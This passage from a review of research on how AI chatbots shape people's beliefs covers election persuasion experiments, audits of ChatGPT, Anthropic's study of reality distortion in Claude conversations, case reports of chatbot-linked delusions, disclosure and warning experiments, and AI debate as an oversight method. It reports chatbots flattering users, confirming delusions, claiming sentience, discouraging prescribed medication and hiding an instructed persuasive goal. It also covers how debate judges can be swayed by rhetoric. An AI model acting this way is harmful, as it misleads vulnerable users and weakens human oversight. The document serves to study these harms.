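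One reply to Tadepalli is that successful influence is harder to find than failed influence. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms might have gone unnoticed and could come to light much later. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of no effect. The reply would be stronger with a prediction about where the missing effects should turn up.

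In at least one field experiment, AI also seems to have persuaded people who didn't know they were in a study. For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators and users objected strongly to the deception, and the researchers decided not to publish the full study. The result fits Tadepalli's explanation fairly well, because everyone who posts in that forum has asked for an argument.

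Another reply is that a chatbot people already use has an audience, which campaigns had to find. Kalla's experiment tested this directly. The covert chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and still changed their views very little, so an audience may not be enough unless its members also want to talk about the subject.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Tadepalli's "no" on whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the real world. Nobody has shown that AI conversations moved a large number of votes in 2026, and the low response rates make it unlikely that campaign chatbots did. The evidence and the response rates could both change by the next election. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that by 2028 voters would be unable to tell AI advertisements from others.

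### What ChatGPT tells its own users

Chatbots may also influence voters when no campaign is involved. CITP Blog describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, conducted in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

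With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by an extra 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The lean came from what the answers emphasised; their sources and tone hardly differed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

A week after the election, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users, this time asking ChatGPT whom each user *should have* voted for, given the issue they cared about most. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78% of its answers to questions about voting cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. Both changes may mean that OpenAI took special care during the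 campaign, although asking in the past tense could also have made the model less cautious.

The audit measured the responses people received, not what they came to believe, and a slant of a tenth of a point would probably have a tiny effect on anyone. The direction of the slant matters more than its size, because Kalla's chatbot opposed its users' views while ordinary ChatGPT leaned slightly towards them. If that lean affected voters at all, it would make those on each side a little surer of their views, without a swing towards either party in the results.

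### A million and a half conversations

Kalla's experiment and the Princeton audit both concern politics, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations on every subject. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, uses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for three kinds of risk. "Reality distortion potential" means that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. The other two are that users might hand over their moral judgements, or their important personal decisions, to the AI. For reality distortion, the ratings were roughly as follows:

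- **None:** Claude is accurate and corrects misunderstandings.
- **Mild:** it flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** it supports a questionable belief or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** it confirms a delusion or gives made-up information.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The paper analyses 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If these are all the model found in the 1.5 million, moderate and severe cases together make up about 0.5%. For the three kinds of risk combined, the moderate-or-severe rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

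These rates are per conversation, and the rate per person could be very different. Severe cases probably aren't spread evenly across users, since the risk was higher among those who seemed vulnerable or emotionally attached to the AI, and a small number of people may account for many of the cases. If the cases were spread evenly, a person who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one severe case that year.

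The classifier is another source of uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". A model that reads only the conversation may also miss ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer about verapamil, though it would detect Claude telling someone that the secret services were following him. The study is therefore better evidence about flattery and delusion than about misinformation in general.

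Outright invention was rare among the cases it found. Claude's most common error was agreeing with users, followed by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for the confirmation and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew as the conversation continued. This resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model, although the records can't show what the same people would have believed without Claude.

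#### Potential harm and confirmed harm

Because a conversation that could mislead someone may not have done so, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or ending a relationship because of what it had confirmed. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. If the 7,200 conversations are all those with moderate or severe potential to mislead, about a tenth of them showed these signs. Most of these users continued to hold the false belief, and few expressed regret.

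Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell Claude. This is plausible, but other errors can make the measured rate too high. Some users may have held the belief firmly before the conversation. When a woman says that her partner is deceiving her, neither Claude nor the model rating the conversation can check whether he is.

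The evidence for a change over time comes from a different set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the models caused the increase. Different kinds of people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters.

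In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Participants in the sycophancy experiments similarly preferred the agreeable chatbot. This should concern any developer that trains its models on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers.

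### Picking up a chatbot's words

Researchers can also look for AI's influence in records of speech and writing, which include people who would never join a study. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, searched transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

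Some of the speakers may have been reading from a script that ChatGPT helped write. Unscripted speech is a better test, and Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek examined 22 million words of it from podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. The speakers seem to have absorbed the words, although they could have picked them up from colleagues as easily as from a chatbot.

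The change in writing is larger but has a simpler explanation. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on unusual increases in certain words. A scientist who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT changes the journal's language without necessarily changing how she writes or thinks.

None of this is good evidence about belief, because a person can start using "delve" without changing their mind about anything. Most of the words that Kobak and colleagues identified were matters of style, whereas the words that surged during the pandemic were about its subject matter. Even those reveal little about opinion, since supporters and opponents of lockdowns both said "lockdown". The spread of AI vocabulary does show that machine-written text can affect people's habits without any attempt to persuade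 them. To learn whether beliefs spread in the same way, researchers would have to track a claim instead of a word, perhaps a mistake that one popular model makes and that hardly anyone made before.

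## Case reports and chat logs of delusional beliefs

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude might have confirmed a delusion, but they couldn't follow one person's belief as it grew. Doctors and journalists have traced how beliefs grew in a small number of people, often by reading their entire conversations with the chatbot.

A delusion is a belief that doesn't change despite contrary evidence. It can be a symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations or disorganised thinking, or of mania, a state of racing thoughts, high energy and little sleep. News reports often call the chatbot cases "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that this isn't an established diagnosis.

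### A question about pi

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, had used chatbots for a couple of years without trouble. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms.

The conversation moved on to Brooks's own ideas about numbers and time, which ChatGPT praised. According to Toronto Life, when he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. ChatGPT asked whether he wanted to write a thesis or name the theory. They called it "chronoarithmics", and over the following days ChatGPT kept telling him he was onto something groundbreaking.

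Brooks looked for other opinions. He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. He also asked ChatGPT for its honest view more than 50 times, Futurism reports, and when he asked whether he sounded crazy, it answered "Not even remotely crazy". These opinions gave him little independent evidence, because his friends were reacting to ChatGPT's presentation of the theory and ChatGPT was judging a theory it had helped to write.

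Brooks stopped believing in the theory after describing it to Gemini, Google's chatbot. The Times report, quoted by Longreads, attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole fantastical story in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with him piece by piece. This is plausible, but Brooks both switched chatbots and started a new conversation, so his case can't show which change made the difference. He has since sued OpenAI.

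### A search for a brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but she had never had psychosis or mania.

After going 36 hours without proper sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. Many of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave GPT-4o more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

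ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it said, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

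Her delusions returned three months later. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had lost sleep while travelling, and she was using ChatGPT heavily again. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

Pierre told Live Science that Ms. A's idea of reaching her brother arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use. The chatbot didn't necessarily suggest it. In the case report, she was the one who asked about an AI version of him, and a chat log doesn't record what she was thinking before she typed. ChatGPT did give her reasons to go on believing, and Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusions to form.

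### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey seeking volunteers harmed by chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. One of the 19 people died by suicide, and others suffered serious damage to their careers or relationships.

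The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings". A Gemini model then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fit it.

| What the message did | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
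| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot said that others admired or would admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

About half of the 19 users' chat logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One chatbot told a user that the idea he had just proposed was the kind that becomes worth billions of dollars.

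The model's coding was only moderately reliable. It agreed with the majority of human coders on 77.9% of a test sample. Corrected for chance, its agreement was 0.57 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.61 among the human coders. For one code, about chatbots exaggerating their abilities, agreement was 0.08. The paper also inconsistently reports the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures count summaries of what the user said as sycophantic, although good teachers also give such summaries.

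The logs also show users and chatbots encouraging each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and about four times more likely to claim or imply sentience. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already more involved may have been more likely to express it.

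The study's biggest gap is that it has no comparison group. Many people discuss their novels or business plans with a chatbot for months without losing touch with reality, and nobody knows how often the chatbot calls their ideas historic. If that rate were also 37.5%, this kind of flattery might still be dangerous for some people, but it wouldn't explain why these 19 spiralled and others didn't. Moore and colleagues say that their codes don't distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

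### Looking for cases in hospital records

Because the 19 logs come from people who reported harm, they can't show how common such cases are. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group tried to find out by screening the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. A search for words such as "ChatGPT", including misspellings, found notes on 126 patients, PsyPost reports. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, or about 0.07% of the patients screened. The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 cases.

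Østergaard believes these cases are a small fraction of the total, since the search could find only what staff had written down. That is probably right, but some of the 38 patients might have got worse even without using a chatbot.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee up to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have made worse, or about one in 7,700. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, because most people who receive mental health care don't have psychosis.

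OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a much larger estimate. It reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University notes, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting anything so rare produces false alarms. For example, if one user in 10,000 showed such signs in a given week, a detector that caught every case but also wrongly flagged six others in every 10,000 would report 0.07%, and six out of seven of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI's detector will also miss people who never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT.

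Even an accurate estimate from OpenAI wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because many people with schizophrenia presumably use chatbots. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has the condition. Bergson and colleagues, who were still citing OpenAI's estimate in October 2026, say that their 0.013% converges with it. The similarity means very little, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages.

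### Cause, accelerant or theme?

Researchers disagree about what the chatbot contributes in these cases. It might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, speed up or worsen an illness that was already developing, or only supply the delusion's theme, as radio and television have done in the past. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires.

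| If the chatbot... | Number of people who become ill | Start of the illness | Effect of stopping chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the delusion | Rises | After heavy use begins | Delusion often fades |
| Speeds up or worsens an illness | Changes little in the long run | Earlier than it would have been | Symptoms ease, but the illness may remain |
| Supplies only the theme | Stays the same | Unchanged | Little change, except perhaps in the theme |

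At least some cases fit the last row. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of using a chatbot. If AI had not existed, they might have had much the same illness, with delusions about something else.

Ms. A fits the middle row best. Lack of sleep and a stimulant could have started her first episode without ChatGPT, and a similar combination came before the second, when ChatGPT was less cooperative. But ChatGPT had helped her build the belief that took hold in the first episode. Brooks is a better candidate for the first row, since his belief grew over days of conversation and ended after he consulted another chatbot. Without a clinical history, though, nobody can rule out a vulnerability that he didn't know about.

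Sometimes the illness clearly comes before the heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began using a chatbot heavily only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. In a study that only compared heavy and light users, his case would count as evidence against chatbots, even though his illness may have led to his heavy use.

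A chatbot can do harm even when something else is the more likely cause of a person's psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause. But ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and might be "a prototype for what's next", and it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused it at first, citing advice from a chatbot. After recovering, he wrote that psychosis had made him vulnerable and that technology had "amplified that vulnerability".

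Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, was the object of the delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. These numbers can't settle the dispute, because the study included patients only if someone had judged that the chatbot made their psychosis worse. The raters also had only doctors' notes, not the conversations.

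Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The two groups were similar in age. Perhaps people are more easily influenced when they don't yet recognise their symptoms as an illness. But doctors also ask more questions when a patient first becomes ill, so they may have recorded more about chatbots.

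A chatbot could also contribute to delusions without agreeing with the user. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that constant availability may lead people to sleep less and withdraw from others, both risk factors for psychosis. If this is the main route, making chatbots less flattering would help less than making them easier to stop using at night. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such habits and a person's existing vulnerabilities combine with sycophancy and false statements from the chatbot.

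### A delusion shared with a machine

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, thinks a user and a chatbot can build and maintain a false picture of the world between them, so it can be a mistake to look for the delusion in the user alone. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that some thinking takes place partly in the tools a person uses. For example, a man with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook does part of his remembering with it, and if the notebook contains errors, what he remembers will be wrong too.

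Osler argues that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, also seems like another person. People normally test their beliefs by seeing whether others share them. A chatbot that accepts a user's version of events and adds to it can make a private belief feel like a shared one, even though the chatbot believes nothing.

Some of Moore and colleagues' logs fit this account well. Users saved special messages and pasted them into new conversations to bring back "their" chatbot, so part of what kept the belief going was stored outside their heads. If the account is right, cutting off the chatbot should also weaken the belief. The hospital in Shah and Morrin's case did this, writing "no ChatGPT" into the man's care plan, and he improved. But he was also sleeping again, had stopped taking drugs and was receiving treatment.

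Osler's account explains Ms. A's relapse less well, because ChatGPT contributed little to the return of her belief about her brother. The account describes how a delusion can be sustained, and all three rival explanations could be true of how it began. Osler's account makes the most difference to treatment, since a doctor who accepts it would want to read the conversations as well as examine the patient.

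### What it would take to find the cause

The most direct test would be to give some people an agreeable chatbot and others a more critical one, and see who becomes deluded. Trying to produce psychosis in people at risk would be unethical. Researchers could still compare an ordinary chatbot with one designed to be safer, and measure early changes such as lost sleep or growing certainty about an odd belief. They would need to monitor participants closely and stop if someone became unwell.

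To study psychosis itself, researchers would have to follow a large group of people who were well at the start. They would record chatbot use as it happened, along with sleep, drug use, family history and earlier unusual beliefs. Clinicians who didn't know how much each person used chatbots would assess who developed psychosis. If 3 in 10,000 people normally develop psychosis in a year, a one-year study would need about 80,000 heavy users and as many light users to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate among the heavy users. Detecting a 20% increase with the same probability would require about 1.4 million people in each group.

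A cheaper design would compare the earlier chat logs of people in their first episode of psychosis with those of similar people who stayed well, a comparison that Moore and colleagues lacked. Researchers would have to examine chatbot use from before the first symptoms, or they would mistake cases like the 19-year-old's for harm done by the chatbot.

Changes in the models could also help show whether chatbots contribute to delusions. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that the model was known for sycophancy, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing over the same period. A sudden fall in new cases after a company replaced a sycophantic model would be stronger evidence, especially if people kept using the chatbot just as much.

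## Tests of safeguards and the rules developers set

One safeguard is to replace a sycophantic model. Researchers have also tested telling people more about the model they are using, and giving them a second model that argues the other side. There is much less evidence on whether companies' rules for their models or governments' laws for companies protect people's beliefs.

### Saying what the chatbot is for

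Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Just before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this protects people from a chatbot trying to persuade them. They asked each of 1,500 British adults about one of 60 policies, such as a flat rate of tax, and had them talk with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had the fact-heavy instructions that worked best in the British study of 2025, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

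One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner saying that the chatbot's messages were AI-generated. A third saw the same label and also learned which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to change their opinion without disclosing that goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when people knew the chatbot's purpose. The AI label probably didn't reduce the effect because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

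People who knew the purpose said they argued back more in their heads. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and they thought worse of the campaign behind it. They didn't become clearly angrier or cut the conversation short.

The drop to 6.3 points may overstate what a disclosure law would achieve. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal gives people an extra reason to distrust it, and a campaign that had to disclose its goal would have no reason to give that order. Some people, having been told that a chatbot would try to change their mind, may also have been reluctant to admit minutes later that it had. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day, and that its accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. An online pharmacy that has told its chatbot to stop customers cancelling orders is unlikely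 to disclose this voluntarily, so they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### A general warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. The warning was that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, for example by presenting only one side. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

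Warned people changed their views 48% less than unwarned people (plausible range 37% to 60%), an average reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no clear difference.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. The models argued against people's starting views unless those were near the middle of the scale, so some of the movement was probably ordinary drift towards the middle. For example, if unwarned people moved 4 points and 1 point was drift, a warning that cut the movement by 2 points would remove half of the movement but two thirds of the persuasion.

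Warnings did not clearly help people who used biased writing assistants, perhaps because people find it harder to notice and discount an assistant's suggestions than a chatbot's arguments.

### More discerning or more distrustful?

A warning makes people more discerning if it weakens misleading arguments more than sound ones. Suppose a chatbot raises belief in a claim by 10 points whether the claim is true or false. If a warning cuts both effects to 5 points, people have become harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones. If it cuts the effect to 3 points for false claims and 9 for true ones, they have become more discerning.

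Neither experiment can distinguish these outcomes, because neither compared chatbots arguing for true claims with chatbots arguing for false ones. Orchinik and Rand leave this to future work. They found that the warning barely affected trust in generative AI as a whole. It fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that suspicion didn't spread to other AI systems, but people could still have discounted every claim in the conversation equally.

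That result seems more likely, since people in the British persuasion experiments had trouble telling which of an AI's claims were accurate, and a warning doesn't help them check. Someone who has just read a warning might discount a correct answer about verapamil as readily as a wrong one. Disclosing intent causes less unwarranted doubt, because the notice appears only on chatbots instructed to persuade, but it would still make a health department's accurate chatbot about vaccines less persuasive. The instruction to argue accurately in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments was more selective, since it weakened the case for the theories much more than the case against them.

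Researchers could test whether a warning improves discernment by giving warned and unwarned people a chatbot that argues for either a true claim or a false one. The warning passes if it reduces the chatbot's effect clearly more when the claim is false than when it is true.

### Two models and a listener

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who can't answer it alone decides which made the better case. During training, the winner gets the reward. The man with the pills could not find a mistake in the pharmacology himself. But if one model told him the drugs were safe together, the other could quote the warning in the leaflet, and he could check that one line.

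Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer about half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology.

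| Study | Debaters and advisers | Correct after debate | Correct after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The AI debaters of 2023 did no better than an AI adviser, partly because they quoted too little useful evidence from the story. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had better models debate the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

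In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. Compared with the adviser, debate helped people with mainstream views by 15 percentage points and sceptics by about 5, though the sceptics' gain could be due to chance. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also includes people judging claims about climate change, and puts debate's advantage at 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

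But few people would choose an adviser that is wrong half the time. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. An adviser that was right on more than about 70% of the claims would therefore have led people to the right answer more often than debate did. Debate is most useful to someone who doesn't know whether the adviser is that accurate.

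Carro and colleagues' result is less certain than the table suggests. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, but the people in that group happened to start about 10 percentage points lower than those who got the single adviser. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 members, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the judgements. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65%, while letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

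The size of the benefit seems to depend on what the listener can check. Khan's debaters could quote from the story, and the system confirmed that the quotes were real. Carro's debaters had no source that the judges lacked, and the judges had to weigh unfamiliar claims against each other. The judges did only a little better than guessing.

### When the truth is harder to defend

Debate rests on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, because exposing a lie is easier than sustaining it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can overcome this advantage. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a tactic such as jargon, extra length or a logical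 fallacy. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon would probably have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly take into account. Only one side used a tactic in each debate. If both sides had, the effects might have cancelled out, unless the lying side was more willing to use the tactics.

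The assumption can also fail without any tricks. A dishonest model could support a false claim with a hundred-step argument that contains one error. The honest model might correctly judge the claim false but be unable to find the error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. If both models learned the same mistake from the same text, neither can expose it. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising the right answer.

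### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies' guidelines for how their models should behave include rules against many of the harms these experiments measure. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to protect users' epistemic autonomy, or their ability to reason for themselves and reach their own conclusions. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced views on contested questions and be wary of promoting its own, partly because Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge could have a large effect on society. The constitution also includes a suggested test for manipulation: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

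Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether a person would approve of relying on it if they thought about it. Someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but if a student has said she wants to improve, Claude should help her learn.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, puts more weight on objectivity. It says a model should never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic can also count. To avoid sycophancy, a model should not change the facts in an answer based on how a user phrases the question, or change its position just to agree. Since October 2025, the Model Spec has also told models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

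The two documents agree on most of this. Anthropic's has more on how repeated help affects a person's thinking, and OpenAI's is more specific about what an unbiased answer looks like. Both mainly restrict the model from pursuing its own goals, but the person who deploys it may have goals too. The Model Spec allows models to write political arguments for a broad audience, as long as these are not misleading or designed to exploit a particular person or group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra was instructed to hide its goal and argued for the assigned policies. In their earlier checks, it had refused to argue for only one of the 60 positions, in half of the test runs. It complied after they softened the wording.

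Anthropic's rules and its models' behaviour also differ. The constitution says that businesses may not use Claude to manipulate users against their interests. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, almost always argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. These results show only how the models behaved under particular instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether following either document leaves users with more accurate beliefs.

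### A moral question from millions of people

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat and says she wants its own view, not a survey of opinions. Millions of others ask the same question and get much the same answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default be reticent about its opinions on divisive issues. It may politely decline to give a view while acknowledging that it has one. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should set out the relevant considerations and perspectives without taking a side, although it may give a clear verdict on fundamental violations of human rights. Under either document, the user would therefore usually get a description of the arguments without a conclusion.

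The first reason to answer is that she asked. A thoughtful friend would tell her, and she can reject the friend's reasons. If a model doesn't state its view, the view may still show in the arguments it picks, where she is less likely to notice it. The disclosure experiment gives this argument some support, since people resisted a chatbot more when they knew which side it was on.

The strongest argument against answering is that one model can shift many people's views in the same direction. If 10 million people ask and the answer changes the minds of one in 50, 200,000 people move the same way. Ten thousand human advisers might change as many minds, but they would disagree with each other, and many of the changes would cancel out. The model could avoid pushing everyone the same way by reasoning from each user's own values, but it might then tell vegetarians that eating meat is wrong and farmers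 that it is fine, which looks a lot like sycophancy.

Balanced arguments give users reasons to consider and leave the decision to them. But someone has to choose which arguments to include, how strongly to state each one and which comes last. Even accurate summaries of historical events moved readers' opinions slightly, depending on who wrote them. Balance can also mislead when one side's case is much weaker. And a person who has already read the arguments may need help weighing them.

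A model that declines to answer a moral question avoids pushing the user directly toward a view. But it also leaves the user without help, and they may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. If the model declines questions about eating meat but answers questions about lying or theft, the user can tell from the refusal which questions the company thinks are open.

A reasonable compromise is to give the arguments first and then, if the user still wants it, a view with the main reason for it and the strongest objection. This lets the user examine the view, but it doesn't solve the problem of one system influencing many people at once. Researchers could compare the three kinds of answer by assigning them at random, then measuring how far people's views moved, whether they moved in the same direction, and how well people could defend their conclusions afterwards. Until someone does, the choice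 depends on how much weight a company gives to the user's request and how much to the risk of shifting a whole population's views at once.

### Risk frameworks and the law

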